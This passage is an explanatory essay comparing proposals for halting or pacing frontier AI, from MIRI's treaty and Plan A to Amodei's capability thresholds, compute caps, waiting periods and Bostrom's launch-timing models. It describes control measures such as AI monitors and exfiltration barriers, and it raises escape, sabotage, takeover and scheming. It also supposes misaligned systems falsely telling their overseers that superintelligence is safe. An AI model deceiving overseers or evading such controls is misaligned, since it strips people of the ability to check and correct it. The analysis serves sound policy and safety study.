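Scher and colleagues accept that a shorter halt of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a long one because five years might not be enough and they doubt that AI systems can be trusted to speed up the research. Leaders could still end the halt early if alignment proved easier than expected. MIRI also thinks that other problems, such as unemployment and concentrated power, would take years to address even if alignment were solved quickly.

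This is a good reason not to set an end date, but it leaves the official without a rule for recognizing when the halt can end. It also depends on governments maintaining the halt for as long as the science takes, and Scher and colleagues concede that they may not. If leaders came to fear that a secret project was about to build superintelligence, they might have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it first, so the halt could end with alignment unsolved.

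### Consensus or technical standards

An earlier exchange shows why some people who fear AI just as much reject consensus as a condition. In October 2023, Greg Colbourn's *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* called for a global stop to frontier AI development until almost all experts agreed it could continue safely. Colbourn would also have accepted a global democratic mandate, ideally by referendum. People could vote to resume even if experts still put the risk of extinction at 1% or 10%, so this route did not require solving alignment.

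Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of doom at around 80% and still disagreed. He thought a global stop was unworkable and wanted governments to enforce policies that let developers keep scaling up their models only if they met hard safety standards. He was not sure what a pause without such conditions would mean. When Colbourn proposed consensus or a democratic mandate, Hubinger called this basically unachievable. He did not trust the world's median voter to judge whether more scaling was safe, and preferred "rigorous technical standards" to "nebulous democratic standards."

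Colbourn replied that the consensus would be among experts, and he expected the public to accept less risk than the experts anyway. He also thought the policies Hubinger favoured served the companies' interest in carrying on as usual.

Hubinger's objection is strong against a referendum on a technical question but weaker against expert consensus, because someone has to write the technical standards and decide that meeting them makes a system safe enough. Hubinger favoured tests of how well developers understand their models, and experts would have to agree on how much understanding is enough. Technical standards do have one clear advantage, which is that an official can check an application against them without first finding out whether the world's scientists agree.

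## The case for requiring only enough alignment for the next step

Hubinger would let developers keep building more capable models as long as they met hard safety standards. Others who broadly agree favour a next-step condition, under which the official would ask only whether researchers can keep the proposed system safe. Each system that passed would help with the research needed for the next one.

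A next-step condition can be judged on evidence from systems only slightly weaker than the one in question, while a full-solution condition has to be judged entirely on evidence from far weaker systems. But the official has to decide again at every step, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one of those steps will produce the first system whose failure nobody can repair.

### From Leike to Carlsmith

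In 2022, while at OpenAI, Jan Leike proposed a minimal viable product for alignment, a well-known early version of this idea. In software, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's equivalent is an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan and Leike's current goal follow the same reasoning.

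Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, generalizes this in a March 2025 essay. The essay distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built so far, from its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks where the range ends and how powerful a system a planned training run would produce. Capability restraint means holding back when that system would fall outside the range.

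He compares this to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for finding it. They can set off without clearing the whole cave, but they must be able to stop until they have cleared the ground in front of them. The lamp only helps if they can see the slime. Likewise, an official who applies a next-step condition needs good forecasts of what the next system will be able to do, as well as good methods for aligning it.

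Carlsmith warns against demanding safety no matter how hard the problem turns out to be. Someone who insists on "provably safe" AI may neglect less tidy methods that would have worked. He also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he dislikes plans that would end in death if it is.

### Stopping and approving

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes that any system of restraint has to stop dangerous development, which he calls red-lighting. It should also let safety research continue, approve further development once that is safe enough (green-lighting), and allow harmless uses of AI. The most extreme proposals only stop dangerous development and put off the rest until there is a scientific consensus or the situation is more stable.

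Carlsmith can see why people would choose a pure stop, with no alignment research on current kinds of AI, if they expect nothing from that research or fear that it will lead to more capable systems. But Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a pure stop for decades, and he thinks they are less likely to adopt one that has no serious plan for ending. If the stop will probably last only a few years, researchers should spend those years working on real AI systems and using AI to help.

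He would also prefer something closer to a responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to match its safeguards to its models' capabilities. The restraints would apply again at each new level of capability, and nobody would assume the problem had been "solved" once and for all. He thinks it misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He is wary of very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety, because the world faces other dangers while it waits.

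Carlsmith would let the standard change with circumstances, for example if unapproved projects were catching up. An official's refusal does more harm when a careless rival will build the system anyway, so a higher probability of disaster becomes acceptable. This may be sensible, but it means that the same system with the same evidence could fail in January and pass in June, because the official would be judging the competition between projects as well as alignment.

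Approval is easier to arrange within one country. A company could submit its safety case to a government body that does not build AI, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. The body would keep the company's secrets, and competition could continue.

Rival countries have no such neutral party. If an international body had Chinese staff, the United States would expect any secrets in its own safety cases to reach Beijing at once, and China would have the same worry about American staff. Leaked methods could also help secret projects and shorten the time a halt could last. Carlsmith considers having the countries share their methods openly, but he expects it to be hard to persuade them, especially the country in the lead. A next-step condition would raise this problem at every approval, rather than only once at the end, as a full-solution condition would.

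### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for moving in steps is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which takes the option that Carlsmith thought would be hard to persuade people to accept. It is a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. Under this course, called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms but not their finished models, and each country can inspect the other's data centres.

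The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each transition depends on something different:

| Transition | Time in the scenario | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Training resumes after a temporary stop | By the early 2030s | The United States and China can check what happens in each other's data centres |
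| The ceiling on capability rises | Early to mid-2030s | Both governments raise it together, no faster than safety allows |
| The ceiling stops rising | Mid-2030s | AI systems match the best human experts |
| AI systems get the final say over some government powers | Around 2040 | People are "very certain" that the systems are fully aligned |
| AI systems start to build superintelligence | Soon after the handover | An alignment plan provably works for superintelligence |

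Neither the first condition, which concerns verification, nor the third, which concerns capability, requires alignment to be solved. Even the long pause at expert level does not require the systems to be well aligned. Alexander hopes that today's alignment methods will more or less work on them, but the safety case rests mainly on control, which means keeping the systems where they cannot do serious harm even if they try.

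The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the expert-level systems did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned models, under strict conditions, to test how well they can hack or manipulate. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling is set below that level.

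The expert-level systems would then spend years on alignment research, starting with work that makes them more trustworthy. Billions of copies could put in tens of billions of researcher-years. If alignment were still unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely. Plan A therefore comes close to requiring a full solution, but only about a decade from now and at a much higher level of capability than MIRI would allow.

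The scenario also offers an indefinite halt, called Plan S, and Lifland points to MIRI's draft treaty as an example. It would favor Plan S over Plan A if an agreement between the two countries seemed likely to last, and if more capable systems seemed likely to help little with safety or to add more danger than they removed. But it suggests that even a well-run Plan S would probably collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, the last of which expired in 2026 after a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

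That record is also a problem for Plan A, whose agreement has to last from the late 2020s until about 2040. If it collapsed in 2037, researchers would have gained several years of work with expert-level systems, but the countries would resume the race with those systems and more chips. As a partial answer, Plan A would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side would lose its machines if the agreement broke down. This might deter a government from leaving, but it would do little about a system that had already escaped.

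The authors are not firmly committed to Plan A. In the online discussion of the scenario, one member of the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A." The member was replying to a commenter who put the probability of extinction, or at least of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the big companies kept advancing in anything like their present manner. The commenter said that watching the companies closely and objecting to bad steps was "not much of a plan." The commenter gave no calculation for the 98% and had only skimmed the scenario, but the objection identifies an important assumption: inspecting each step helps only if some of the steps are safe.

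### Amodei's thresholds

Amodei's proposal needs no agreement with China. In November 2026 he outlined a law with five principles, the last of which he calls pacing the frontier. The law would set capability thresholds, and the government would stop a company from training or deploying a model that crossed one unless the company had also made "corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by Lifland).

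This goes further than what Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked for in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The November outline also covers training and use inside the company, where a model could escape or sabotage research before any customer saw it. Companies would have to assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally.

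Suppose the law set a threshold at the ability to do most of an AI researcher's job. A company whose next model was likely to cross it would have to show that its safety work had improved to match, and the government could stop the run if it had not. Below the threshold, the company could continue. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe nobody could build it safely. Unlike Plan A, the outline includes no long wait at a fixed level of capability.

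It is hard to define a "corresponding" improvement in safety. A company might halve the rate at which its models misbehave while making them capable enough to do ten times as much damage each time. Both safety and capability would have improved, but the expected damage would be five times as high. A law would have to specify how much improvement each threshold requires, which amounts to defining an acceptable level of safety.

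Amodei believes that companies can make the risks "very small", though never zero, with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts this. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not think that running a company very well, with a moderate amount of caution, will be enough for superintelligence.

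Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block individual models. Westover, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, fears that companies would get approval for dangerous systems, since nobody knows how to make a convincing case that such a system is safe (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, 2026). Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block training. The government's judgements would be open to dispute, but Lifland prefers them to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

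### How risk adds up over repeated steps

A step can look safe even when the whole series is dangerous. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probability of catastrophe at each step, given that all the earlier steps went well. Over *n* steps, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

What matters most is how the risk changes from one step to the next. In each of these cases, the first step has a 1% risk:

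| Risk at each later step | Total after 20 steps | Total if the steps never end |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of the step before | 2% | 2% |
| A tenth lower than the step before | 8% | Just under 10% |
| The same | 18% | Certain catastrophe |
| A tenth higher than the step before | 44% | Certain catastrophe |

An official who approved each application because its risk was only 1% would accept a total risk of about 18% over 20 steps, probably without deciding that 18% was acceptable. To keep the total below 1%, the official would have to limit the risk of each step to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new AI system that precisely, so the official could not tell whether an applicant was within the limit.

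A supporter of moving in steps might answer that the risk per step need not be tiny at first, as long as developers can show that it tends to zero. Over an endless series of steps, that is not always enough. If the risk is 1% at the first step, a half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, catastrophe is still certain eventually. This problem is mostly theoretical, because the total risk is about 3.5% after 20 such steps and about 13% after a million. Over a limited number of steps, the total risk depends on how high the risk per step starts and how quickly it falls.

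There are reasons to expect it to fall, since each generation of AI gives researchers a better subject to study and a better assistant. Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could not deceive or scheme in any serious way. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

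It could also rise. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems may become less aligned on the way to superintelligence, because they will pursue goals more independently and be better at scheming. They will also have options unlike any they had in training, and be clever enough to draw strange conclusions from what they learned there. Existing evidence does not show which tendency will be stronger. Even if the official applied the same limit at each step, a next-step condition could work well if it falls and fail badly if it rises.

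Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if the company learns something from each step that makes the next one safer, which requires time to study the results and a willingness to act on them. Without that learning, splitting one training run with a 1% risk into two runs with a 0.5% risk each leaves the total practically unchanged.

They also don't help much with a fault that shows up only in systems able to take over. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the standard alignment method has such a fault. The official might approve 19 steps without any trouble, but if the twentieth system is the first able to take over, it would still carry a 5% risk. This case worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and it is why supporters of moving in steps need some evidence about that last system beyond the good behaviour of the earlier ones.

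### Handing over to AI systems

In Leike's proposal and in Plan A, people eventually give AI systems most of the work of aligning later ones. Carlsmith supports this because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and he thinks building AI systems that can do the work safely is worth a serious effort even if alignment is hard. Those systems need to be honest about their results and try their best, but they do not yet need to know how to align a superintelligence. People can begin with tasks whose results they can check, and can take the work back if something looks wrong.

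Handing over decisions is harder to reverse. In Plan A, aligned AI systems would get what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while human leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. If a president tried to launch nuclear weapons in a coup, the AI would refuse. A system that can overrule a president can probably also resist being replaced, so people have to be right about its aims when they approve the handover.

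They would also be choosing who makes the later judgements. Alexander writes that if the AI systems said it would take until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should wait until then. This is sensible if the systems are aligned, but misaligned systems might report in 2041 that they were sure, and by then people could not check the claim. A mistake at the handover would therefore also affect the decision about superintelligence.

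*The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, takes a similar view of the final stage. By then, AI systems would act faster than people could follow and in ways people struggled to understand, and recovery from a major error would be unlikely. Developers would already need to have succeeded "decisively on the big core safety challenges". According to the essay, adequate safeguards would exist at that stage only because AI had sped up safety research earlier. Its approach therefore relies on gradual progress until close to the end, then sets a standard that leaves little room for partial success.

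The handover still requires somewhat less than a full solution. The systems would be about as capable as the best human experts, so human experts could at least partly judge their work. The systems could also be trustworthy without knowing how to align superintelligence, as long as they would look for a method honestly and admit it if they failed. But the official would need almost as much confidence in them as in a superintelligence, because so much of what followed would depend on them.

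Plan A and MIRI's treaty agree that nobody should build superintelligence until people have very strong reasons to think it is safe. MIRI wants the long wait to begin now, while Plan A would first go on to expert-level systems because it expects them to make the wait shorter and more productive. Plan A's choice is right only if people can reach that level safely and then stop, at a time when AI would be far more useful and profitable than it is today.

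## The case for dropping the test: limits on pace and weighing the cost of delay

A full-solution condition or a next-step condition requires an official to judge whether a system will be aligned enough. Some people would base the decision on something else. Researchers at the AI Futures Project would limit how fast companies can improve AI, regardless of how alignment research is going. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a question of timing, because waiting makes the launch safer but people keep dying in the meantime.

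### The argument against safety cases

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project objects to what he calls safety-case-based pacing, under which a company must convince outside auditors, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

Westover mainly objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have no agreed principles to apply, so their decisions would be confusing and open to dispute. They might also find no strong evidence of danger in a very dangerous model. Westover expects the auditors to say yes because companies and governments will badly want progress to continue. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval."

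This prediction is about politics as much as science. If nobody can make a compelling case, a strict official would refuse every application, and the scheme would amount to a ban. Westover lists excessive delay as a possible but minor problem. He thinks officials are much more likely to lower the standard than to stop an industry.

He also thinks a test applied to finished models comes too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Likewise, if a company develops at full speed until a model fails the test, it may have too little time to secure its computers, and governments may have too little time to reach an agreement.

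Better tests would not solve this. Westover imagines a magic box that always knows whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, and argues that relying on it alone would still be a mistake, for several reasons:

- Thieves could steal a model that the company had decided not to deploy, or the methods for building it.
- Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, while a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.
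- Companies might avoid releasing models, or avoid giving them tasks on which they could misbehave, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

The objection about theft is weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which would require companies to assess their security whenever they started training a new frontier model. The objection that nobody can make a compelling case is harder to answer, and it is even stronger against a full-solution condition, which requires such a case for superintelligence.

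### Caps on computing power

Westover proposes that the US government slow AI research directly, as a stopgap. It could ban companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. It could also cap the computing power they use for that research, perhaps at a tenth of their level at the end of 2026, or at zero.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a cap might work. A company would log every job run on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It would then publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, the share of a company's computing power spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety research and other work that adds little to capability rises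 from 4% to 11%.

An official could enforce such a cap without any opinion about alignment, but would still have to decide which jobs count. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and they admit that this category is hard to define precisely. Much alignment research makes models more useful, so the cap could slow some of the research it is meant to leave time for.

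They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean the period when AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. An earlier analysis, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), supports the general idea that less computing power means slower progress. It measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and finds that this length grows half as fast if computing power does. The result assumes that AI systems do not set off an explosion through better software alone, but the people proposing caps fear that kind of explosion.

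A cap can also change over time. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed that the government measure frontier models' capabilities and adjust each company's required allocation of computing power to match. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A complete pause that came too early would provide extra time when safety work achieves less, and would stop people from finding out when the critical period would come.

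IFP, a think tank in Washington, would wait for evidence of danger before slowing anything. Its researchers want the government to identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources elsewhere, such as into new applications. This brings back a test, but it would measure how dangerous the research has become, which may be easier than measuring alignment. Westover would begin slowing down now, because he thinks incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in already show that full speed is unsafe.

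### Waiting periods and the delay they buy

Amodei's proposed law includes capability thresholds and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. He calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop." He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, which then build theirs, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

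Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own calculations on the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |
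| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

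Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, not just to major releases. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that companies maintain it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain why even a 60-day wait gains only about four months. Researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the next one.

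These estimates share a model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they are not independent. They also start from an unusually early forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress substantially. If AI contributes less to research than the forecasters think, making companies wait to use new models would also delay progress less.

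Amodei and Lifland judge the six-week delay very differently. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may indeed lose much of its lead. But Lifland is estimating when AI will become dangerous, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed. He thinks the estimate that this pushes back the date by 2 to 3 days is too low, though probably not by much.

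Anthropic may get more from the six weeks than this suggests if it uses them to improve security and alignment as planned. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will postpone the training further if necessary. The length of the delay therefore depends on the kind of judgement that a fixed waiting period avoids.

Only the cap on computing power would create a delay close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. The waiting periods in the table are all much shorter. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

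### When to lift a limit

A limit on pace delays dangerous systems but does not make anyone refuse them. Under a 15% cap, the intelligence explosion would still come, about a year later than without the cap, whether or not alignment researchers had used the year well. The official would need some other reason to tighten the cap, relax it or turn it into a halt.

If AI development leads to a point where one failure would kill everyone, a limit on its pace only changes when companies reach that point. A supporter of such a limit could reply that speed limits on roads work well without an end date, but driving isn't expected to lead to a point where one crash would kill everyone.

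The people who propose the limits mostly accept this. Larsen and Dean want governments to spend the extra year setting up something more durable, such as Plan A or the treaty that MIRI drafted. Westover wants an international ban on advanced AI until there is "a science of how to safely build powerful AI," or perhaps Plan A. His proposal therefore still requires evidence of safety eventually, and his argument against safety cases applies to the present, when nobody can judge them well.

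Lifland describes one way a pause could end without such evidence. He would stop AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The decision would then depend partly on what a rival was doing, as with Carlsmith's flexible standard.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

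Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of advanced AI widely known. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and ageing. On this view, it may be worth delaying superintelligence to make it safer, but not indefinitely.

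His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. An average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average, and that a failed launch would kill everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to about 33%.

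This calculation uses the earlier formula for weighing a false pass against a false fail, with losses measured in years of life. Each person loses 40 years if there is a false pass and 1,360 if there is a false fail that is never corrected, so the official should approve the launch if the chance of disaster is below 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%.

In practice, people can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom's model of this choice has four main variables:

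- *p* is the current chance that a launch would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

Waiting reduces the chance of disaster at a rate of *r* × *p* a year. During the wait, though, people die at the rate *m*₀ and miss the long life they would have had if the launch had succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The survivors at least get to live through the waiting time itself, which is worth *m*₁ of a long life for each year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

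*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

Rearranging this gives the point at which to launch:

*p* ≤ (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The threshold is then about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to reach it. At that point the official should approve the launch, even though it has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because the deaths from ordinary causes during another year of delay would outweigh what another year of safety work would save.

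The table applies this threshold to different rates of safety progress. The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 3.9 years |
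| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.7 years |

An official who followed this rule would approve a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone if safety research was making little progress, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. The same official would refuse a launch with a 5% risk if safety work was cutting the risk by 90% a year, since a few more months would remove most of it. Under an alignment test, the safer system would always have the better chance of approval. The timing rule also gives companies that want early approval an incentive to show that safety research has stalled.

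The best time to launch can depend heavily on values as well as facts. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If they are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives, it is best to wait 4.4 years. Two officials could therefore agree about a system's safety but disagree by decades about when to launch it.

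### Waiting near the end

Before superintelligence is possible, safety researchers have to study weaker systems. Bostrom expects their work to speed up once they have a system that could be launched, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. He predicts a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to get to a launchable system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it.

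This approach is almost the opposite of Westover's advice to slow down well before the point of danger. The approach assumes that people can safely have a finished system without launching it, and that they will be able to stop when they are most tempted to launch. If the system can escape or deceive its developers during the pause, then the pause is the most dangerous period as well as the most productive one for research.

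Bostrom also considers a version of the model with tests, in which nobody knows the risk at the start of the pause. It could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of passing.

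By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the official's estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. The best policy is to launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after fails. Such a test helps the official decide but doesn't settle the decision, since the official may reasonably refuse after one pass and approve after several. Its value depends on how much real tests can show and whether the people in charge will act on the results.

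### Future generations and consent

Bostrom considers only people alive now. If he also counted everyone who might live in the future, extinction would be much worse, and deaths during a delay would matter less by comparison. He acknowledges this and leaves that analysis for another time. In 2003, he argued that from this wider view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

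Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%. For the same AI system, Bostrom's model of people now alive gives a best launch time of 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%.

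Even counting future generations does not justify demanding perfect safety, because waiting has its own risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, built an earlier model of this trade-off and was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder therefore reached the worrying conclusion that sharing safety techniques might not always reduce the risk of extinction, since it could encourage such people to deploy AGI.

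The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient accepts a risk for themselves, while whoever launches a superintelligence accepts one for everyone. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But even if a date suits the average person, people who would have preferred to wait may not have consented to it.

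An official could not use average life expectancy as the only test, because a launch that killed most people could still raise it. Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140, and hardly anyone would call that acceptable. Bostrom's later models allow for the falling value of extra years, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

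The mathematician Olle Häggström, who replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom argues that older people should generally be more willing than the young to take the gamble, but this assumes that both groups agree about the odds. The polling behind the *Statement on Superintelligence* suggests that most people have not accepted this gamble.

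### Whether a halt would ever end

The harm from refusing a safe system depends mainly on how long the refusal lasts. Under Bostrom's assumptions, an average person loses about 34 years of expected life if a successful launch is delayed by a year, and 1,360 years, or 40 times as much, if it never happens. So anyone who expects a halt to become permanent has a much stronger reason to risk passing an unsafe system than someone who expects it to last a few years.

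In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much. Badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a tiny harm compared with the danger. She also sees little risk of an extremely long halt, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares their worry about such a halt to being on fire and refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again, though she admits she may be missing something.

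In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) fears the outcome that Grace finds so unlikely. The blogger argues that rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which in turn depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. After that, AI would advance only as computer chips gradually improved. The blogger would accept even a moderate risk of extinction if the alternative were never building superintelligence.

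This explains a slow restart better than a permanent stop. If chips kept improving, training a powerful system would become cheaper, and investors would have more reason to return. They could also see that the technology worked, because a halt on frontier training can leave existing systems running.

Bostrom offers a better explanation of how a halt could last forever without anyone choosing a permanent one. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer, just as a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, waiting would usually suit them, and their successors would have the same reasons to delay.

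Bostrom expects competition to prevent an endless halt in most cases. For example, a leading company that uses its lead to pause will face pressure to resume once a rival catches up. The danger is greater with a single dominant developer or an international body that has broad discretion over timing. A tightly enforced treaty therefore carries the greatest risk of an endless halt, though it also gives the best protection against a careless rival.

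A clear condition for resuming training could reduce that risk, because the body would have to grant approval once a developer met it. Bostrom thinks that allowing development only when it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that it could be hard to write sensible standards precisely enough. A condition as vague as "alignment is solved" would not help much, since the body could always ask for a little more evidence.

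## Is alignment a threshold or a matter of degree?

If alignment had a natural dividing line, as water has a freezing point, the officials in charge of a halt would only have to find out which side a system was on, and they could not keep asking for a little more evidence.

People who call alignment all-or-nothing can mean three different things:

- The property is all-or-nothing. A system is either aligned or not, and nothing can be 90% aligned.
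- The consequences are all-or-nothing. Systems can be more or less aligned, but everything below some level leads to the same disaster.
- Knowledge of it is all-or-nothing. Either people can be sure that a system is aligned, or their evidence is worthless.

A sea wall shows how one of these claims can be true without the others. A wall can be any height, but in the worst storm the sea either comes over the top or does not. Before the storm, engineers may be 80% or 99% sure that the wall is high enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that developers get only one chance is about consequences, so it could be right even if alignment came in very fine degrees. There would then be a threshold for the official to find, but it would depend on the conditions the AI faced as well as on the AI itself.

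### Systems that help to correct themselves

The best argument for a real threshold is one Paul Christiano made in 2017. An AI is corrigible if it helps people find and fix its faults and lets them change it or switch it off. Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible AI tends to become more so. Even a rough idea of what its overseers want is enough for it to predict that they would like it improved. It therefore accepts corrections and points out possible mistakes, and if it helps to build a successor, it tries to make one that serves the overseers better than it does.

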